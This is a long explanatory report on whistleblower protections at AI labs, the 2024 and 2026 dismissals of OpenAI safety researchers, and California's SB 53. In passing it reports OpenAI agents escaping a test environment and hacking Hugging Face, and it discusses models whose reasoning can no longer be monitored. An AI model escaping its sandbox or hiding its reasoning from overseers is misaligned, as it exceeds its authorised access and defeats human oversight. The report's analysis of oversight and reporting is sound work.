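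OpenAI staff anywhere can report concerns to outside authorities, including regulators, law enforcement and Congress, without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate for good-faith reports. It names the California Attorney General's hotline, which staff can use to report breaches of SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues". This exception is important because staff don't have to try an internal channel first or show that the danger is large.

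But the exception depends on the recipient's legal role, not their expertise. The engineer can write to a prosecutor who knows nothing about toxins, but not to a university specialist who could quickly tell her whether the instructions would work. The exception may also exclude some government experts. OpenAI's definition covers bodies that enforce laws or have legal authority to receive reports, so a public institute that only does research on AI safety may not qualify.

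It is also unclear whether she can give the authority her logs. OpenAI permits her to report "concerns", but its theft rule exempts taking documents only where the law protects doing so. She would probably need a lawyer to find out whether the law protects taking the logs.

Anthropic asks staff who report outside the company to avoid unnecessary disclosure. This is sensible, since a regulator can start an inquiry into a skipped test without receiving instructions for making a poison. But the employee has to judge what is necessary. If she sends too little, the regulator may not be able to tell a serious warning from a misunderstanding, but sending too much may go against the company's request.

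OpenAI also forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct, and Anthropic similarly protects staff who refuse to take part in a violation of the RSP. If a manager told the engineer to falsify a test record, she could therefore refuse.

An employee would have less protection if the model had passed every required test and she still thought it would kill people. Releasing it would break no rule, so refusing to help would not count as refusing to take part in misconduct. OpenAI would protect her for raising the concern, but not for declining the work. She also takes a risk if she refuses and is wrong about the facts, because OpenAI protects reports based on a reasonable mistake but does not say whether it would protect a refusal based on one.

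### Who can stop a launch or a training run

OpenAI's policy does not authorize individual employees to stop a launch or training run because they think it is dangerous. They can escalate the concern and wait for someone with authority to act.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer can presumably stop a release by withholding approval. The governance rules in the RSP mention no similar power for other staff. Anthropic does commit to delay in some situations. For example, if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. An employee who believes Anthropic has broken one of these commitments can report noncompliance or refuse to take part,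 but the RSP does not authorise her to enforce the delay herself.

Some staff can probably stop a training run or a launch as part of their jobs. The engineers who run a large training job must be able to shut it down when the hardware fails, and a launch may need the approval of several teams. The companies have not published their instructions for these cases, so outsiders do not know whether an engineer on duty may stop a run because the model is behaving alarmingly, or must first find a manager.

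For everyone else, refusing is a weak way to prevent harm. The engineer can refuse to do the work, but the launch will go ahead if a colleague is willing to do it.

### Six responses to a skipped test

The table applies OpenAI's policy to six things an employee in California might do if she believes that a launch skipped a safety test that the company's Preparedness Framework requires.

| What she does | Company rule that applies | Does OpenAI protect the act? | Would a larger harm change the answer? |
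|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Raises it in a team channel | Ordinary discussion, which OpenAI encourages | Yes, if she acts in good faith | No |
| (b) Uses the hotline | A misconduct report if the team skipped the test on purpose, otherwise an AI safety concern | Yes, if she acts in good faith | No, though the report might go higher |
| (c) Tells the California Attorney General | External reporting to an authority | Yes, without prior notice, if she acts in good faith | No, though the law has its own conditions |
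| (d) Messages an outside evaluator on a private app | Unauthorised disclosure and unapproved channels | No, unless OpenAI has approved the contact, the information and the app | No |
| (e) Tells a reporter | Unauthorised disclosure, including media leaks | No | No in California; possibly in the EU |
| (f) Blocks the launch | Refusal to take part in misconduct, or the security rules, depending on how she does it | Yes, if she only refuses to help with a deliberate violation; no, if she bypasses access controls | No |

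She has to be careful even in the team channel, because OpenAI could treat it as mishandling data if she pastes in restricted test results that some members should not see. She can avoid this by naming the missing test and leaving out the results.

The message to an evaluator is the hardest case, because developers increasingly want their staff to work with outside evaluators. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in their October note that many of the company's researchers already do. Whether the employee can write to one therefore depends on what OpenAI has approved, and staff may not know. In a letter that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers dismissed in 2026 asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They had an obvious interest in calling the rules unclear, but OpenAI's published policy supports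 them, since it forbids unauthorised disclosure but doesn't explain how to get authorisation.

At Anthropic, the answer for (d) could be different. According to the Hindustan Times story, the company agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. It told employees to share information with them, except for categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. An Anthropic employee could therefore probably tell METR about a skipped test, though not necessarily on a private app. If the test was inadequate because of an unusual feature of the model's architecture, she might have to leave out that explanation. She could not share more if the danger were greater, because the exception depends on the type of information.

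Whether (f) is misconduct depends on how she blocks the launch. If her job includes approving the release, withholding approval is ordinary work. If a manager asks her to help release the model and she knows the team deliberately skipped the test, she can refuse. But if she logs into a system she has no right to use and disables the release, she has bypassed an access control. OpenAI's policy has no exception for preventing a disaster this way.

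### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI also used to restrict what staff could say after they left. According to a May 2024 report by Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Futurism, the company's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

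The terms Piper described went well beyond protecting secrets. Under a confidentiality agreement, a former employee can still criticise a company using public information. Under these terms, a former employee could not say that OpenAI tested its models too little, even if she relied entirely on the company's own publications. Business Insider, citing Vox's reporting, quotes an employment lawyer who called threatening equity that had already vested "egregious and unusual".

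Vox then obtained the company's documents. According to a passage that the blogger Hasnain quotes, one letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the letter. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed the problem only about a month earlier.

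Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threats to take back equity. Gizmodo argued that the leaked documents suggested otherwise, because they showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. His signature does not prove that he had read the relevant clause, but five years is a long time for a company's leaders to overlook a term that threatened their colleagues' largest asset.

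Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, lost trust in the company's leaders and left without agreeing to additional confidentiality obligations. He remained free to criticise the company, but at the time he had good reason to think he would lose his equity.

After the reports, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses, released former staff from them and removed them from its standard exit papers. Even if it is true that nobody lost vested equity, the threat could keep people quiet without OpenAI carrying it out, especially since those who signed could not warn others about it.

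The Information reports that in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate a different restriction, an alleged requirement that OpenAI staff get permission before approaching regulators. The exit agreements had mainly silenced public critics, but such a rule would also have stopped staff from going to the authorities on their own. It is unclear what came of the complaint. Under OpenAI's current policy, staff do not have to notify the company before reporting to an authority.

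Former staff were still not free to tell the public everything they knew. When Kokotajlo and others published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that he had made only one specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage. He said that, in the view of some staff, Microsoft had not tested an updated GPT-4 properly before adding it to its Bing search engine. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that he might have said so little because of other agreements staff had signed as a condition of their jobs. That is plausible, but he might also have had no stronger evidence, and outsiders cannot tell which while the agreements remain in force.

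Anthropic now promises in its RSP that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, or from revealing that the clause exists. A former employee can therefore say in public that she thinks a release was reckless. But the promise does not release her from her confidentiality obligations, so she may still be unable to publish the test results she would need to convince others.

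## The dismissals of safety researchers at OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers in April 2024 and three more in autumn 2026. Both times the company accused them of mishandling confidential information. Four of the five have publicly disputed this and linked their dismissal to the concerns they had raised. The fifth, Pavel Izmailov, has given no known public account.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

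OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to a report by The Information relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. The Decoder guessed that it was news of Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project, mainly because the project matched their work. This is weak evidence, and Aschenbrenner's later account of the alleged leak involved a quite different document.

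Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview, which Zvi summarised in *OpenAI #8* in June 2024. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI did too little to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its algorithmic secrets and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He shared the memo with the board after a major security incident. By his account, HR then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

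He said a team later went through his communications, and interviewers asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. The leak they cited was a document of brainstormed ideas that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, which he said was already his team's public position. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document, and objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders, including a think tank. He said such conversations were normal at OpenAI.

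His most serious claim is that OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned. If this is true, OpenAI punished him more severely for taking a concern to its own board, the highest level to which anyone can escalate within a company. If OpenAI wanted concerns to go through managers first, since directors can't read a memo from every employee, that would justify sending the memo back to a manager but not dismissing its author.

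This is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, a point Zvi stresses, though he largely believes it. OpenAI had not publicly responded when Zvi wrote, more than a week after the interview. Company politics may also have played a part. In November 2023 the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and Aschenbrenner declined to sign the letter in which most employees told the board to resign. The Information described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had been involved in the attempt to remove Altman. If OpenAI wanted to dismiss him for political reasons, the memo and the leak could both have been excuses.

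Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his first equity would have vested. He could have kept the equity, worth close to a million dollars, by signing the exit documents, but he refused so that he could speak freely. He probably believes his own account, given how much money he gave up, but he could still be mistaken about the company's motives.

In the summer of 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI how it protected whistleblowers, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy two months later.

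### The work on keeping models' reasoning readable

The three researchers dismissed in 2026 were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were known for their work on the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. A developer who reads it can sometimes catch the model planning something it should not do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described this opportunity as new and fragile, because developers could lose it by building models that do more of their thinking internally, in a form nobody can read. Korbak and Balesni led the paper before they joined OpenAI, and their co-authors included Wang and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper recommended that developers build standard tests of how well people can monitor a model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it (The Next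 Web, 2026).

In summer 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing efforts to develop more opaque models. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's draft in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

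If this is accurate, Balesni roughly followed OpenAI's policy for raising safety concerns and got permission before going outside the company. But whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on the model's architecture, which OpenAI guards more closely than almost anything else. A warning about opaque models that was precise enough to be useful to an outside expert could therefore give away the design.

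Wang worked on a different cause, slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. She coined the term "pacing" for this, according to the letter she and her two colleagues later wrote. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

### Korbak's work with METR

That same month, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, with help from Redwood.

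People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he raised concerns internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. He describes himself as the main technical point of contact.

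METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. While Greenblatt was investigating OpenAI's agents for METR, he was also campaigning against a kind of model that OpenAI might want to build. Korbak's job gave him a reason to discuss the agents with Greenblatt, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss that kind of model. Neither the job nor the permission would have covered everything the men might say in a private chat.

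METR's report, published in late August, revealed how large the attack had been. In their letter, the three researchers described the investigation as unprecedented and said that OpenAI was developing its internal policies in real time. According to Financial Express, they also wrote that Korbak believed he was following the company's policies and norms when he talked to the evaluators to build trust.

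### The leak investigation

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also warned publicly about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a list of questions, including how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", two technical changes to Astra, would affect oversight, and why OpenAI had deployed a model that it acknowledged would be harder to monitor.

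The three researchers were unusually outspoken during these weeks. On 10 September, Balesni wrote on X that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Within weeks of the article, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time.

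Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do keep a thief who steals a phone from reading old conversations. But they also keep a company investigator from reading them. Once the suspicious messages were gone, the researchers could no longer use their phones to prove the messages were harmless, and OpenAI might never be able to prove they contained secrets. It was much easier to establish that the researchers had used an unapproved app than that they had leaked anything.

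### The dismissals and the open letter

About a week after the phone inspections, OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The news broke on 1 October. In its first statement, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three unnamed people mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (AFP, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, The Standard). The company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

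On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They had apparently sent it earlier, because an OpenAI research leader answered it in a staff memo on 7 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that in the letter they denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

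The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to make sure people can still monitor its most advanced models, and to let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the safety field. They also asked OpenAI to set clear rules on outside contact and to share the letter widely among its employees.

Their individual posts were angrier. The Indian Express (2026) reproduces Korbak's, in which he says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave him no details of what he had said or done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email.

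### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's research leaders answered publicly on 9 October. They said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said OpenAI had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter that keeping advanced models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

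The claim about OpenAI's history contradicts Aschenbrenner's account. OpenAI could say that it dismissed him for sharing a document with outsiders, but he says it told him that the memo was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned.

OpenAI did not give more specific reasons, according to Associated Press (2026). It gave NPR a little more detail, saying that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (published by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In the Wall Street Journal's late October story about the phone inspections, a spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes OpenAI as finding a "pattern of misconduct",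 again without details.

OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normal, and publishing accusations against former employees could be unfair to them and legally risky. But Balesni invited the company to write to the three researchers directly with any specific concerns. It could do so privately, though its lawyers might worry about the letter turning up in a lawsuit. By late October, the researchers said they still had no written explanation of which information they had supposedly mishandled.

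### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit from California

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

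The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The label doesn't quite fit, because they say they leaked nothing and there is no public evidence that any of them reported OpenAI to an authority. They had raised concerns with colleagues and executives and talked to outside researchers, partly because their jobs required it.

In the House letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If the story is right, these employees raised the problem in discussion, as OpenAI asks worried staff to do, and events proved them at least partly right. OpenAI had not mentioned their warnings when it answered an earlier letter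 from Rep. Greg Casar. Casar's office (2026) had already called that answer insufficient in early September because OpenAI had not released the logs he requested.

Casar and his colleagues set a deadline of 13 November. There is no known public answer from OpenAI.

Three days after the deadline, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but no court has tested the state's allegations. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of obstructing its inquiries and answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for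 a problem every major AI lab has found.

The reported claims in the lawsuit concern the attack, not the dismissals. The case could still reveal internal records about how OpenAI treated warnings before the attack, and perhaps about Korbak's work with METR. The three researchers are not known to have filed a lawsuit or agency complaint.

### The two accounts of each dismissal

The public statements from OpenAI and the researchers leave different gaps for each person.

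| | What both sides accept | What they dispute | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He worked with METR on the Hugging Face incident and used Signal | Whether the way he communicated broke company policy | Which messages or information it objected to |
| Balesni | He discussed safety with outside organisations | Whether he revealed company secrets | What it thinks he revealed, and what it had authorised him to share |
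| Wang | She had access to an executive's inbox | Whether she mishandled information | What she did wrong, if the access itself was not the problem |
| All three | OpenAI dismissed them after an internal investigation | Whether their safety concerns played any part | The further breach of trust |

OpenAI's explanation of Wang's dismissal is the hardest to follow. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not, and the messages kept appearing among her own in her phone's mail app. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she told the executive at once, asked IT again to remove her access, and shared nothing.

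She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the inbox, but the company's spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that it did not have a problem with the access itself. Both statements could be true if OpenAI believed she had misused something she read. If so, it has not publicly said what. If she did only what she describes, it is hard to see why OpenAI did not treat it as one of the good-faith mistakes its research leaders promised to forgive.

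Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, but using Signal for it was not approved. Balesni's case depends mostly on what his permission covered. An executive who approved a conversation about keeping reasoning readable may not have meant to approve every example that would make the argument persuasive. Outsiders can't tell whether Balesni exceeded his permission without seeing the authorisation and the document he sent.

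### The evidence about OpenAI's motives

Balesni says OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals were a pretext, and Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The timing gives both claims some support. OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact with METR, a leading internal advocate of readable reasoning, and the employee who had coined "pacing" within about a month of METR's embarrassing report. It gave them no written reasons, and the explanation it gave Wang doesn't fit well with what it said later.

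Some evidence also supports OpenAI. The leak investigation followed a real news story about one of its most closely guarded secrets, and investigators questioned other employees too. OpenAI had given Korbak the METR role although he complained about METR's access. It also tolerated much public criticism from its staff. There is no public sign that it dismissed the other employees who signed the pacing letter, many of whom presumably shared Wang's views.

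OpenAI's agreement with the researchers' recommendations is weaker evidence because, as Zvi points out, the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. He is sure that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, given OpenAI's record. That record, which includes threatening former employees' equity, is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't rule out a genuine leak.

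After the Journal's report, Balesni also raised a more innocent explanation, saying that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". This would fit many of the known facts. On this account, investigators looking for a leak found deleted messages between two suspects and an outsider, and executives who had spent the summer dealing with rogue agents decided they could no longer trust either man. The executives might sincerely believe that safety advocacy had nothing to do with their decision, even if they would have given a less troublesome employee the benefit of the doubt.

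The public record isn't enough to establish whether OpenAI's explanation was its real reason or a pretext. It would help to know how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rules without criticising the company. If engineers on other teams discussed work in disappearing Signal messages and got only a reminder, that would count heavily against OpenAI. Its explanation would be much more believable if it had dismissed several of them.

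### How far the case tests procedure against harm

OpenAI's public reasons for the dismissals all concern how the researchers handled information. The company has not said that anything they disclosed hurt it or anyone else. It praised their contributions to safety, but has not said that it considered the value of their outside contacts in deciding to dismiss them. This is what one would expect if OpenAI judged them by procedure.

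However, OpenAI could have weighed the harm in private. Suppose it believed that one of the three had helped reveal how Astra's architecture works. A rival could copy the design and build more models whose reasoning nobody can read, which is what Korbak and Balesni wanted to prevent. A serious leak would then count against the researcher under a harm test as well.

The researchers also defend themselves mainly on procedure. They say that they had permission, informed their managers, removed secrets and followed the norms of the time. None of them claims to have broken a confidentiality rule because the danger justified it. They come closest in a passage of their letter quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, where they call AI "not a normal technology" and argue that staff must be free to work with outside experts, but there they are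 arguing for more permissive rules, not for breaking the existing ones.

So the case does not show how OpenAI would treat an employee who admitted an unauthorised disclosure and proved that it had prevented a disaster. The dispute also shows how much a procedural test depends on the procedure being clear beforehand. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still developing its policies for the METR investigation during the investigation itself. Both could be right if the general rule against sharing secrets was clear but nobody had written down which facts an investigator like Greenblatt was allowed to know, or which app Korbak should use to tell him.

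If the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext, the case is better evidence of how OpenAI can use its rules against critics than of how it applies them generally. Many employees probably break rules on unapproved apps, stray emails and imprecise permissions sooner or later. A company that wanted to remove a critic would therefore often find a violation, and could truthfully say that the critic had broken the rules.

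### Reported fear among remaining staff

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that they would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. She also wrote that people at OpenAI were hearing vague rumours that discredited the three.

All of this comes second-hand, from people in a dispute with the company. OpenAI's current staff had said nothing publicly when Zvi wrote about the case in October. They may have kept quiet because they were afraid, because they trusted the investigation, or because they had been told not to comment. An anonymous survey would be better evidence than their silence, but no public one is known.

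Still, the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Its employees know that talking to METR was part of Korbak's job and that he lost the job over how he did it, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what he should have done differently. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI could reassure its staff without discussing the three researchers, by publishing the rules on outside contact that they asked for. There is no public sign that it has done so.

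The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That had not happened by late October. OpenAI announced that month that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

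## What the law protects, and when the size of the harm counts

No court has decided whether the law protected the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026. Much of what they describe, such as conversations with outside safety researchers, would be hard to defend under American whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports to managers and public authorities. European law gives staff more protection for disclosures to other people when the danger is serious.

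### Reports of lawbreaking in California

In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing whistleblower law for people who work on the most advanced models, because most of them are in California. The law protects all employees, public and private, who report information to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a law or regulation.

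The size of the harm is irrelevant under section 1102.5. The law protects an employee who reports a trivial breach of a filing rule, but not one who reports a deadly product that is legal. The institute gives the example of a company releasing a model despite tests showing that, with a little manipulation, it can give extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. If the release breaks no law, the section does not protect a tester who warns the government.

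Section 1102.5 also forbids company rules that prevent these reports, but makes an exception for rules and disciplinary action that protect trade secrets. An employee who needs to reveal a trade secret has to rely on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It gives her immunity from civil and criminal liability if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

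This immunity lets the engineer from the earlier examples show her logs to a lawyer before she knows whether anyone broke the law. It does not cover a warning about a danger she knows is legal, however large. It also does not excuse breaking into a system to get the logs. It protects her from liability for disclosing the secret, but not from being fired.

### Why reporting only internally can cost protection

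In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress gave people who report securities violations strong remedies against retaliation, including double back pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected violations to senior management but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the company dismissed him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

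AIWI lists this ruling among the risks that AI staff should consider before they report internally. But internal reporters still have some protection under the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers mainly publicly traded companies. That Act doesn't provide double back pay, and employees must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, a deadline Somers missed.

Digital Realty matters to AI staff only when a safety problem is also a securities problem, for example because a company misled investors about its tests. In that case, an employee who raises the problem internally first, as OpenAI prefers, could lose Dodd-Frank's protection if the company fires her before she contacts the SEC.

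### The danger SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*). The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

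The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies, but a salesperson who sees her results probably does not. An earlier draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The Institute for Law & AI had praised this because outside testers may be the first to notice a danger, but the legislature dropped both groups from the final law.

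A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

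- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

The instructions for contaminating a town's water supply could meet this test, since a town has more than 50 people, but only if they amount to expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The risk also does not count if people can find substantially similar information in public sources other than AI models. The university specialist could probably tell the engineer whether a textbook contains the same instructions, but SB 53 does not protect her if she sends him the logs.

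SB 53 sets a much higher bar for severity than for probability. A 5% chance of poisoning thousands of people could qualify as a foreseeable and material risk, but the near-certain deaths of forty people could not, unless there was also enormous property damage. The law also excludes some serious dangers because of how they arise. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that an earlier draft would not protect someone who warned that a model gave excellent guidance on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. The final law lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 50 but still covers only the same broad kinds of incident.

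### When breaking a company's own rules becomes illegal

SB 53 also protects covered employees who report violations of its other requirements, even if nobody is in danger. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework requires a test and the launch team skips it, the company may have broken state law.

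Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of state law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees it does not cover. A salesperson who learns that colleagues skipped a required test is therefore protected when reporting it to the state. The narrow definition of a covered employee matters most when the company followed all its rules and the model is still dangerous.

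SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger or a violation only if she tells the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the issue. It does not protect reports to a journalist, to METR, or even to California's Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 requires to collect reports of AI safety incidents from developers and the public.

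It is less clear whether SB 53 protects an employee who reports to a compliance officer who neither manages her nor works on catastrophic risk. If the company has told staff to contact that officer, a court would probably find that she is protected, since SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally.

### The anonymous process

Large developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report these dangers and violations anonymously. Every month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

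This can stop a middle manager from burying a report, but it doesn't give the engineer a decision before next week's launch. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require the company to delay a release in the meantime. The first monthly update could arrive three weeks after the model is released.

An employee can use the anonymous process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded fear could therefore use the process correctly and still lack protection if the company identifies her.

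SB 53 requires developers to inform covered employees of their rights, either through notices at work or in writing once a year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law but counts this requirement among its useful features. Developers can also open their reporting process to people beyond covered employees. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not restrict who can use its anonymous channel for SB 53 concerns, and takes this as a sign that the company may treat all employees as covered.

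### Proving retaliation under SB 53

An employee who sues must first show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal or other punishment, even if it was not the main reason. The developer must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This demanding standard makes it harder for a company to win by pointing to a minor rule that the employee also broke.

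But the engineer can still lose her case if she breaks confidentiality. SB 53 forbids contracts and policies that prevent covered employees from making these reports to the listed recipients. If she sends her logs to both the Attorney General and a newspaper, the company can argue that it would have dismissed anyone for leaking to the newspaper.

A court can order temporary relief before the case ends, which might include giving the employee her job back. It must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights, and the company cannot suspend the order just by appealing. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. SB 53 does not set a formula for damages, but she can add claims under other laws. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million are for failures such as not following a published framework, not for retaliation.

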